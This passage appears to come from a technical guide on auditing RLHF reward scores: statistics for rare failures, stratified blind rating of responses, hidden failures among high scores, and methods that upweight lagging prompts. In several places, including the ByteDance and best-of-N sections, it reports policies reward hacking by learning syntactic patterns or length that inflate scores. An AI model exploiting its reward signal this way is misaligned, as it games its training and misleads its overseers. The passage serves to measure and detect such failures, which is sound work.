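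If you find no failures in 1,000 responses, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, since at that rate you would see none about 5% of the time. For other sample sizes, the equivalent rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses.

These calculations assume independent responses. Eight responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than eight responses to different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, then K responses to each of N prompts are worth about

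N · K / ( 1 + (K − 1) · ρ )

independent responses. With 1,000 prompts, eight responses each and ρ at 0.5, the 8,000 responses are worth about 1,800. Taking 100 responses per prompt would raise this only to about 1,980, whereas one response to each of 8,000 prompts would be worth the full 8,000. The correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. For a failure rate, you calculate that share from pass-or-fail results, which may differ from the share for the raw scores.

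If 80 of those 8,000 responses fail, treating them as independent gives a range of 0.8% to 1.2% for the failure rate. Allowing for the correlation widens it to between 0.6% and 1.6%. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another test with groups of related questions.

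A bootstrap accounts for the correlation without a formula and works for every statistic here. In each round, you draw 1,000 prompts at random from your 1,000, allowing repeats, and for each prompt drawn, you take all its responses from both policies. You then recalculate the change in the statistic. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing individual responses instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow.

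The bootstrap can't reveal failures that are missing from the sample. If just one prompt in 1,000 produces all the terrible responses, about 37% of the redrawn sets will omit it, and the interval for CVaR will be very wide or misleading. The effective sample size for CVaR is the number of responses in the tail, so with 1,000 independent responses, CVaR for the worst 5% depends on only 50. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an error bound for bounded scores that shrinks as this number, αn, grows. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) proves bounds for CVaR only when the tail isn't heavy, but its bounds for quantiles don't require this. A quantile is therefore steadier than CVaR when a few extreme scores dominate.

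You can also put an error band around the whole cumulative curve. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees, with 95% probability, that the true curve lies within √( log(40) / 2n ) of the measured one. With 1,000 independent responses, the band extends 4.3 percentage points on either side, which is too wide to be useful for a 1% tail. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) uses the inequality to derive limits for CVaR. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) derives limits on the quantiles and CVaR of a language model's losses from several kinds of band, including the Berk-Jones band, which is tighter than the DKW band near the ends of the curve.

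A paired comparison of two policies' failure rates uses the prompts on which only one of them fails. If the policies from before and after training each answer the same 1,000 prompts once, there might be 12 failures before training and 22 after, with 7 prompts failing both times. Five prompts then failed only before training and 15 only after it. If training made no difference, a split of 20 prompts at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. An unpaired test on the same data gives about 8%. An unpaired comparison needs about 2,300 prompts per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

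Testing many thresholds or quantiles increases the risk of a false alarm. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Wilcox and Rousselet found about half that rate when they tested nine deciles without a correction. They recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and applies a stricter limit to the smaller ones.

Software for much of this already exists. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that compares models on the same questions and accounts for repeated sampling. Pingouin, another Python library, draws quantile-difference curves with bootstrap intervals, following *Beyond differences in means* (Rousselet, Pernet and Wilcox). If your data contain several responses per prompt, it is worth checking that the tool resamples prompts before you rely on its intervals.

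## Checking whether the scores match the responses

A long lower tail shows that some scores are low, but those responses may not be poor, and responses with higher scores may not be good. You can check by having the responses judged independently, through human ratings, a correctness check or a model that took no part in the training reward. If you then choose a score cutoff, such as the 5% quantile, each response falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it scored above or below the cutoff and whether it was judged good or poor.

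| | Poor response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Score below the cutoff | Real failure | False alarm |
| Score above the cutoff | Hidden failure | Real success |

A team that reads only its lowest-scoring responses can count the false alarms, but it will never come across a hidden failure.

### Rating responses from every part of the distribution

Suppose a trained policy has answered 10,000 held-out prompts once each, and you have the budget for 500 ratings. Before anyone reads a response, you define "poor" with a question that raters can answer yes or no. You then sort the responses by score, divide them into five bands and draw 100 at random from each. Making the top and bottom bands narrow gives raters enough of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

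Raters should see the prompt and the response, but not the score, the band or the policy that produced it. They should also see the responses in random order. A rater who knows that a response scored −6 will look harder for faults, and one who has just read thirty bad answers may go easy on a mediocre one. Raters may still recognise the trained policy by its longer answers or recurring phrases.

The results might look like this:

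| Score band | Responses | Poor among 100 rated | Estimated poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 500 | 60 | 300 |
| Next 20% | 2,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Middle 50% | 5,000 | 6 | 300 |
| Next 20% | 2,000 | 4 | 80 |
| Highest 5% | 500 | 30 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 120 of 500 | 1,230 |

The raters called 120 of the 500 responses poor, which is 24%. That figure is far too high for the policy as a whole, because the sample contains too many responses from the ends. The correct estimate multiplies each band's failure rate p by the band's share W of all responses and adds up the results, which gives 12.3%. With n ratings in each band, its standard error is

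√( sum over bands of W² · p(1 − p) / n )

This is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 9.3% to 15.3%.

With the cutoff at the 5% quantile, there are about 300 real failures, 200 false alarms, 930 hidden failures and 8,570 real successes. Reading the entire lower tail would find only about a quarter of the poor responses. Most of the others have ordinary scores, in bands where failures are uncommon but there are many responses.

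A simple random sample of 500 would have estimated the overall rate just as precisely, but it would have included only about 25 responses from each end, too few to establish that the highest scores were suspicious. If the overall rate matters more to you, extra ratings are most useful in the middle band, which contributes most of the uncertainty. Rating 300 responses there instead of 100 would narrow the range to between 10.0% and 14.6%.

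Raters also make mistakes, which matter most where failures are rare. If the raters in this example wrongly called 4% of good responses poor and missed no real failures, the true failure rate would be about 8.6% instead of 12.3%, and the band with four failures might have none. Having a second rater check every response the first called poor, and some of those called good, shows roughly how often raters make mistakes. Raters often disagree when quality is a matter of preference. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum accuracy of a reward model on some older preference collections at 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another.

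A language model can rate far more responses than people can, but the ratings depend on which model is used. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had two models label the quality of the prompts in samples of 30,000 from each of two public training collections. Qwen2-72B labeled far more of them "excellent" than Llama-3.3-70B did. The researchers chose Llama because its labels were more evenly spread, but a more even spread doesn't prove that the labels are right. It is safer to have people rate a few hundred of the same responses and see where the model disagrees with them.

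An evaluator can compare two policies by mixing their responses into a single batch for the raters and weighting each policy's results by its own band sizes. It helps to use the same score cutoffs for both. For example, among responses scoring between 3 and 4, raters might call 5 of 100 poor for the reference policy and 20 of 100 for the trained one. The same score would then correspond to worse responses than it did before, as you would expect if the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

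### Low scores on good responses

Many false alarms arise because reward models score responses to some kinds of prompt lower than others. Suppose half of the prompts are mathematics problems, with a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and half ask for creative writing, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the lowest 5% of all scores lie below about −2.6 and come entirely from creative writing. A mathematics answer that scores 1 is three standard deviations below the mathematics mean, but it would be near the 35th percentile of all scores, so someone reading only the lowest 5% would miss it.

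*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that scores were distributed differently in different task domains. The researchers therefore normalised the scores within each domain before using them to select training prompts. Normalising also makes a tail easier to interpret, because it compares each response with others from the same domain. But it puts 5% of every domain into the lower tail, even if the policy does very well in one domain and very badly in another. Rating some responses from each domain shows which domains need attention.

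A finer adjustment compares each response with another response to the same prompt. Djuhera and colleagues did this when they used the Magpie framework to annotate single exchanges between a user and a model. A reward model scored each response in the collection and a baseline response that a reference model wrote to the same prompt. They reported the first score minus the second. A response that scores −1 against a baseline of −3 therefore gets +2, while one that scores 4 against a baseline of 5 gets −1, although its raw score is 5 points higher.

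Subtracting the baseline's score removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, so zero means the response scored the same as the baseline. The result still depends on how good the baseline is. For example, an adequate response might score −1 if the baseline is outstanding.

Even after this subtraction, Djuhera and colleagues found that responses to clear, specific prompts scored higher than responses to badly written ones in both collections. These collections were for supervised fine-tuning, so the finding doesn't describe a policy after RLHF, but it suggests checking the prompts when a low tail appears. If they are vague, the policy may have had too little information, and the best response may have been to ask for more details. Responses in longer conversations tended to get good ratings even when the opening prompt was weak, often because later messages cleared up the confusion. However,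 a language model rated those conversations from 0 to 5 with no baseline, so the ratings aren't directly comparable with the reward-model scores.

Other false alarms are errors by the reward model. RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Most of its pairs have a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs. In 2024, Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% of ordinary chat pairs right, but only 57.2% of pairs built around trick questions and subtly different instructions, where guessing would get 50%. A low score on a question of the second kind is therefore weak evidence that the response is poor, even though the same reward model is reliable on ordinary chat.

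Reward models sometimes misjudge refusals. RewardBench has 490 pairs where the policy should refuse and 250 where it should answer a harmless question that contains alarming words. ArmoRM, the best open model in the 2024 results, got 92.2% of the safety pairs right, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used as a judge, got 69.2%. In each mistake, the model scored a correct refusal below a harmful answer, or a needless refusal above a useful one. Some low-scoring refusals may therefore be correct, so it helps to read the prompts before treating a tail full of refusals as a failure of the policy.

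Reward models also become less accurate on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested this with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. A small Skywork reward model ranked correct answers above wrong ones with 81% accuracy when it saw the problem and the answer together. When the question was shuffled, accuracy fell to 64%, although the answers were the same. This change was deliberately crude, but RLHF also alters how a policy writes, so the scores need checking again after training because an audit of the reference policy's responses may not hold for the trained policy's.

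### High scores on poor responses

Hidden failures are the more dangerous kind because training makes high-scoring responses more common. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends* contains one of the few published inspections of them, described in an earlier section. About 90% of the paper's 5 million new prompts had scores above 0.5, the score for a response rated equal to a reference response.

Having 90% of the scores above 0.5 was a warning sign. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, it was the best of several responses from the supervised model, as picked by a Bradley-Terry reward model. The scores therefore implied that the policy nearly always beat a strong reference. Yet the same paper reports that RLHF performed only about as well as taking the best of five responses from the supervised model. If the references were roughly that good, about half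 of the scores should have been above 0.5. You can do this check before reading any responses, provided the score has a meaningful midpoint.

The researchers attribute the inflated scores to certain syntactic patterns that the policy had learned to produce. They describe the affected share as "a substantial portion", which shows that hidden failures existed but doesn't give a rate. If they had rated a blind sample of responses from each score band, they could have measured the rate and how quickly it rose with the score.

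#### Length

Long answers are a common source of undeserved high scores. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues found a strong correlation between output length and reward. A correlation alone doesn't prove that the reward model is biased, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

You can test directly for length bias by taking 100 responses that raters called good, adding a closing paragraph to each that repeats what it has already covered, and scoring them again. The additions make the responses slightly worse, so any general rise in the scores is an error. You can also use your existing ratings to check whether, among responses of similar length, those with higher scores are still better. If the link between score and quality disappears, much of it may have come from length. Raters can share this bias, which is one reason to ask them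 a specific question about correctness or usefulness instead of asking for a general impression.

#### Problems with known answers

The cleanest evidence about high scores comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check which answers are correct. Two papers from 2026 use mathematics and programming problems to study best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model scores N responses and only the highest-scoring one is kept. This involves no training, but a larger N favours higher-scoring responses, much as RLHF does.

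Gui and colleagues describe the result with a curve Q(u). Here u is a response's rank by score among responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average quality at that rank. The expected quality of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the probability density for the winner's rank, u. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. A reward model that is accurate almost everywhere can therefore still select poor responses if its errors are in that top 1%.

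The audit from earlier in this section gives a rough version of Q(u). From the lowest band to the highest, the shares of good responses were 40%, 80%, 94%, 96% and 70%. If those rates also held for the score bands of each individual prompt, selecting by score would have the following effect:

| Responses to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected response is good | 88% | 91% | 90% | 81% | 71% |

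The mean score of the selected responses would rise at every step. Choosing between two responses helps because it avoids many of the bad ones with low scores, but choosing among 64 hurts because the winner nearly always comes from the highest score band.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can fall only if Q(u) decreases somewhere. To see how often this happens, they tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a public collection from 2024 with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than responses overall in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program chosen at random.

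A benchmark result would not have predicted all of these failures. Eurus-RM-7B scored 86.3% on RewardBench's reasoning section, where code counts for half the score. But its accuracy on MBPP+ was highest when it chose between two programs and 5.9 points lower when it chose among 32.

The researchers also compared ways to predict where a limit on N would help. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen problem case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The share of correct answers among the top scores had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy, measured on the same tasks, had 0.972. A measure of how widely the top scores were spread, which used no information about correctness, had only 0.355. Only nine of the 130 cases were problem cases, so these comparisons rest on few failures, but they support the view that the shape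 of the upper tail was a poor guide to whether the answers in it were correct.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain that a wrong answer can get the highest score even when correct answers score higher on average, if the scores of wrong answers vary more. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

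| Score | Share of all answers | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 4.6% | 99% |
| Above 1 | 38% | 34% |
| Above 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Above 4 | 0.26% | 74% |
| Above 5 | 0.02% | 93% |

In this example, the lower tail is an excellent guide to wrong answers, but high scores don't identify correct answers well, and they become less reliable the higher they go. A histogram of all the scores would look unremarkable, with a single hump that leans slightly to the left. This problem can occur without heavy tails, which cause the failure in Kwa and colleagues' theory, and without any training against the reward model.

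For bell curves with these means μ and standard deviations σ, where c stands for correct and w for wrong, Yano and colleagues estimate that selection starts to do harm at around

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) )

samples, which is about seven here. They then scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a policy, using six reward models that had ranked highly on a successor to RewardBench. Correct answers had higher mean scores across the settings they studied, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. One of the Skywork models was the main exception.

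Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early that needs no correctness labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores for a problem and treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers. On problems where selection had been doing harm, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation. It is useful for deciding when to stop sampling, but it can't replace an audit because it assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which is one of the things an audit is meant to check. Both papers deal only with problems with checkable answers, and neither tests whether the same pattern holds for advice or creative writing.

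#### Telling good responses from better ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on open-ended requests separately for stronger and weaker responses. It scored responses with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and weighted from 1 to 3. A smaller model checked which criteria each response met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met.

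On 1,000 prompts, the researchers compared the rubrics' choice between two responses with GPT-4.1's own choice. The initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weak base model, which the researchers call the low-reward region, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B.

The second figure is lower than a coin toss would achieve, but the researchers counted every tie as an error. Two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria and tie. If 30% of the pairs had tied, the rubrics would have agreed with the judge on 58% of the rest. The two regions also differ in which model wrote the responses, so the gap may partly reflect pairs that were closer in quality and harder for any method to rank.

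Revising the rubrics helped somewhat. When GPT-4.1 added criteria that distinguished between pairs of very good responses, agreement in the high-reward region rose to as much as 49.2%. In long training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly in GPT-4.1's comparisons, while those trained with the best revised rubrics declined much later.

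GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and made the final judgements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two sources of preferences would not confuse the comparison. In an audit it would be a serious weakness, because any fault that GPT-4.1 fails to detect would be missing from both the rubrics and the judgements. The health and finance runs also used benchmarks based on experts' criteria, which showed similar declines and provide somewhat more independent support.

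### Three reward models with the same histogram

*Chasing the Tail* also contains a theorem that shows how little a histogram can reveal on its own. Suppose the quality of the reference policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a response with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The reward model may put some responses in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. After ideal training with a KL penalty, the average quality is

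∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) )

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. The KL divergence depends only on β, and so does the distribution of scores, which is proportional to e^(u/β). Neither is affected by the reward model's mistakes.

With β at 0.1, three different reward models give these results:

| Reward model | Mean score | KL divergence | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
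| Ranks every response correctly | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Ranks the worse half in reverse order | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Ranks the better half in reverse order | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

The mean scores match because the histograms are identical. You couldn't use the scores and the KL divergence to distinguish a policy that beats 90% of the reference responses from one that beats 60%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy among the best responses matters most for training. That is true of the average, but a reward model can be good enough to train with and still be useless for finding the worst responses. Training with the second reward model in the table barely harms the policy, since fewer than 1% of the policy's responses score below 0.5 afterward. But the reward model ranks the responses in that group in exactly the reverse order, giving the lowest scores to the best of them.

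A histogram gives only the row totals for the four cells, which are the numbers of scores on either side of the cutoff, and doesn't show how many responses in each row are poor. Even a small random sample of ratings helps a lot, because it estimates the total for the "poor" column. If 12.3% of all responses are poor and only 5% are below the cutoff, then at least 7.3% must be hidden failures, even if every low-scoring response is a real failure. Ratings from each score band then replace that minimum with an estimate, which was 9.3% in the example.

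## Training harder on prompts that lag behind

Ordinary RLHF maximises average reward, so a small group of prompts has little influence on training. Several methods give more influence to prompts that lag behind. They find these prompts in different ways, and few researchers have measured whether the worst responses improve.

### Splitting responses into two groups

Group-invariant learning is the method that Zheng and colleagues compared with PPO in their second histogram. It aims for a policy that earns the same average return on every group of data, where the return is the total reward for a response after the KL penalty. Nobody has to label the groups. Each round of training has four steps:

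1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. A classifier attached to the last layer of the value model gives each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups.
3. The algorithm calculates the average return of each group, R₁ and R₂.
4. One update changes the classifier to move the two averages further apart. Another changes the policy to raise the mean return and bring the averages closer together.

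The policy's objective, with λ as the weight on the variance, is

maximise E[ return ] − λ · Var( R₁, R₂ )

For two groups, the variance is ((R₁ − R₂) / 2)². The classifier maximises this variance and the policy's objective penalises it, much as in adversarial training.

The classifier assigns responses, not just prompts, so the worse group doesn't have to consist of difficult prompts. In the first section's example, prompt P had scores of 4, 4 and −5. Putting the −5 in one group and the two 4s in the other would give the largest variance. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can also distort the split, because a prompt with a low constant looks difficult even if the policy answers it well.

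The method also changes the KL penalty. It multiplies the coefficient β by the probability that a response belongs to the better group:

reward = r(x, y) − β · p(better group | x, y) · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

With β at 0.05, a response with a 90% probability of belonging to the better group has a penalty coefficient of 0.045, and one with a 20% probability has 0.01. The policy can therefore move further from the reference policy where its returns are low. Because a probability can't exceed 1, no response gets a larger coefficient than it would under a fixed β, although Zheng and colleagues describe this as a larger penalty for the better group. Some of the benefit may come from a weaker penalty overall.

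### How the variance can fall for the wrong reason

Suppose group A has an average return of 4, group B has 0, and the groups are the same size. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4. If B rises to 1, the variance falls to 2.25. If A falls to 3 instead, the variance also falls to 2.25, although nobody has gained anything. Only the mean distinguishes the two changes, so the weight λ matters a great deal:

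| λ | Objective at the start | If B rises to 1 | If A falls to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

With λ at 1, making group A worse improves the objective. For two groups of equal size, this happens whenever the gap between them is larger than 1/λ. At 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the risk is small in this example, but B also gets little extra weight, since a slight gain for B counts only about 8% more than the same gain for A. In the actual method, returns add up over the words of a response, so these thresholds don't carry over exactly.

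With the weight λ set to 1, the method lost to PPO with a KL penalty on both harmful prompts (27.4% wins, 36.9% losses) and summaries (23.7% wins, 33.3% losses). Zheng and colleagues say it still beats PPO when λ is between 0.01 and 0.1, although at 0.05 it lost slightly more summary comparisons than it won. A drop in the better group's performance would explain the poor results at 1, but win rates alone can't confirm that this happened.

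### What the method achieved on Llama 2

Human raters, who couldn't see which policy had written a response, compared the method with PPO with a KL penalty:

| Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Helpful | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |

The margin over PPO without a KL penalty was much larger on harmful prompts, at 65.8% to 8.4%, but that version of PPO was unstable. On harmful prompts, human raters preferred the new method to DPO by only 30.5% to 26.5%, and GPT-4's ratings showed no real difference.

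Zheng and colleagues report significant results from a chi-squared test of whether wins, ties and losses each make up a third of the total. The test doesn't compare wins with losses, so two equally good policies that produced 20 wins, 60 ties and 20 losses would still give a p-value of about one in nine million. For harmful prompts, 100 comparisons would yield about 39 wins and 26 losses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. With 200 comparisons and the same percentages, that figure would be less than 4%.

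The researchers also removed parts of the method and tried two older ways of favouring the worst group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) maximises the return of whichever group is doing worse. Just Train Twice, as they adapted it, adds a multiple of that group's return to the ordinary objective. GPT-4 compared each version with PPO with a KL penalty:

| Version | Harmful: wins to losses | Helpful: wins to losses | Summaries: wins to losses |
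|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4% to 25.9% | 29.5% to 6.7% | 34.1% to 17.7% |
| Variance term, fixed KL coefficient | 35.2% to 28.5% | 24.6% to 9.2% | 31.3% to 22.9% |
| Adjusted KL coefficient only | 31.1% to 30.1% | 23.4% to 19.5% | 29.3% to 24.4% |
| Group DRO | 31.0% to 21.7% | 20.9% to 13.6% | 25.9% to 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.1% to 20.1% | 23.4% to 10.6% | 27.9% to 23.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the variance term. The full method won most often, but on harmful prompts Group DRO and Just Train Twice lost less often. A team that mainly wants to avoid making responses worse might prefer one of them. Neither method rewards lowering the better group's return, because that doesn't raise the worse group's.

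Zheng and colleagues also tested their new method on unfamiliar data, using safety prompts from another collection and news articles to summarise. It beat PPO with a KL penalty more often than it had on familiar data. On summaries, its losses to PPO without the penalty fell from 32.2% to 12.8%, which could mean that the new method generalises well or that PPO generalises badly without the penalty.

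None of these win rates measures the lower tail, because a win rate doesn't reflect the size of each loss. The gap between the groups narrowed in the training curves, but that alone doesn't show that the worse group improved.

### Keeping only the new prompts with low scores

Pre-PPO is a simpler method from *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the ByteDance study that found reward hacking among high-scoring responses. The researchers first ran PPO on a million original prompts and five million new ones. They then normalised the new prompts' scores within each subject area, kept the lowest-scoring 10% (about 500,000 prompts), and retrained on those and the original million.

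These scores are relative to a reference response, so an arbitrary constant is less of a problem than with ordinary scores. The policy's responses scored above the reference on about 90% of the new prompts, so the lowest 10% were roughly the prompts on which the policy did not appear to beat it.

Pre-PPO raised the average score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1 on the harder of two test sets. The researchers reused prompts they had selected with a model of about 25 billion parameters, so the selection seems to carry over between model sizes. A separate strategy, which starts training with coding prompts, then adds mathematics and finally everything else, brought the average to 35.4. With both strategies together, the human evaluation score rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01).

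The averages don't show some of the losses. With Pre-PPO alone, the large model's score rose from 28.0 to 30.8 on science and mathematics but fell from 36.3 to 35.9 on following instructions and from 36.8 to 36.1 on understanding context. With both strategies, coding scores rose, but annotators more often saw problems with how code was displayed.

The researchers argue that low-scoring prompts are harder to learn from and less open to reward hacking. On the smaller model, Pre-PPO matched ordinary training for the first 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000 while ordinary training levelled off.

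Their follow-up analysis suggests that Pre-PPO helps mostly by leaving out some prompts. When they put the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back, performance improved slightly. They concluded that the harm had come from creative writing and role-play prompts, where the reward model's scores reflected large differences between responses but not subtle ones. Pre-PPO may therefore do more to avoid inflated scores in the upper tail than to improve responses in the lower tail. The test averages don't show whether responses to the selected prompts improved.

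### Optimising for the worst group

Some methods build the worst case directly into the objective. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train for the least favourable mix of prompts within a set distance ρ of the training mix:

maximise the minimum over mixes D of E_D[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

In practice, the method reweights the examples in each small batch. Suppose a batch has ten examples, each with a weight of 0.1. With ρ at 0.1, the worst example's weight doubles to 0.2 and the best example's drops to 0. With ρ at 0.4, the worst example gets half of the weight.

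Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models, with uneven results. For a 2-billion-parameter model, setting ρ to 0.2 raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 72.9%, but accuracy in its weakest category, the difficult chat questions, fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. With ρ at 0.4, the average dropped to 61.0%. They also trained policies with the robust version of PPO and tested whether they gave the better response in each pair a higher probability. In a single run with ρ at 0.1, the average rose from 48.7% to 52.3%, but the weakest category rose only from 31.1% to 32.0%. These results give little reason to expect large gains for the worst group.

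Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, report a clearer gain, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They start from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an alternative to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation, so GRPO needs no value model.

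Their method sorts prompts into bins by how often recent sets of eight attempts included a correct answer. It gives each bin a weight proportional to exp(η · L), where L is the bin's recent average loss and η sets how sharply the weights differ. If η is 1 and there are two bins with losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight. In what they call a toy study, the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with their method. This is one of the few direct measurements of a worst group, though the reward came from correctness checks rather than a reward model.

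In the main runs, the method raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in eight attempts from 56.3% to 63.7%. Late in training, however, most of the extra weight went to bins 6 to 8 rather than to the hardest prompts. In those bins, roughly 60% to 90% of recent sets included a correct answer. The choice of loss may explain this, because GRPO's advantages average to zero for each prompt. Before the policy changes on a batch, a prompt's loss therefore reflects mainly its KL penalty rather than how often the policy fails.

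Panaganti and colleagues also tried sampling more responses to the prompts with the noisiest gradients instead of reweighting prompts, while keeping the total number of responses fixed. The gains were similar. Extra samples make a rare correct answer more likely to appear, which reweighting cannot do.

### Weighting prompts by difficulty

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explain why GRPO neglects hard prompts when every answer is either right or wrong. If a share p of the responses is correct, the prompt's effective weight is √( p(1 − p) ), which is largest when p is one half. One of their alternatives uses 1 − p:

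| Correct responses out of 16 | Weight under GRPO | Weight under 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

When all 16 answers are wrong, the new weighting makes every one of them less probable but can't give the policy an example of a correct answer.

A 3-billion-parameter base model started at 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Training it with GRPO raised accuracy to about 74%, while the weightings that favour hard prompts raised it to about 80%. But on two models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the new weightings made no meaningful difference. This second result is probably the better guide for RLHF, which also starts after supervised fine-tuning.

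Other researchers would instead put the extra weight on particular responses. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards prompts when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that, on the hard prompts that remain, DAPO strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards rare correct ones, and it proposes giving the correct answers more weight. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) likewise identifies the rarity of correct answers as the bottleneck on truly hard questions.

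Reward-model scores are rarely exactly equal, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a spread of 0.01 points has nearly the same influence as a spread of 2 points. This counteracts the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues found, but if the small differences are noise in the reward model, GRPO amplifies it.

### Low scores that more training can't fix

All these methods assume that a low score marks something the policy could usefully learn. In the previous section's audit example, 40% of the lowest-scoring responses were good, so a rule that gave low scorers extra weight would put much of that weight on responses that didn't need fixing. If the reward model ranks the responses to a prompt in the wrong order, extra training on that prompt makes the policy's responses worse. A looser KL penalty increases this risk. For example, some reward models give low scores to responses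 that ask for more details, so a policy trained with a looser penalty could learn to answer vague questions by confidently making something up.

Labelling errors could also explain why Mandal and colleagues' reward models got worse as ρ increased. A large ρ concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss, which are likely to include comparisons that annotators labelled wrongly. Mandal and colleagues give a more general explanation, which is that a large ρ requires the model to be robust to too many different mixes.

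Other prompts may be too hard. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, using rewards that gave more weight to correct answers on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on levels 1 to 3 solved 29.0% of level 4 problems and 14.9% of level 5 problems, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% when training included all five levels. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full set, so the smaller training set doesn't account for the difference.

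Yadav and colleagues attribute the harm to noisy gradients from problems the model almost never solves. Some long answers also reached the length limit before giving a result, so a low reward didn't always mean the reasoning was wrong. Hard problems made little difference overall for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the researchers expect them to help models above 70 billion parameters. By contrast, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) argues that selecting examples by difficulty can make GRPO learn much more efficiently when labels are expensive.

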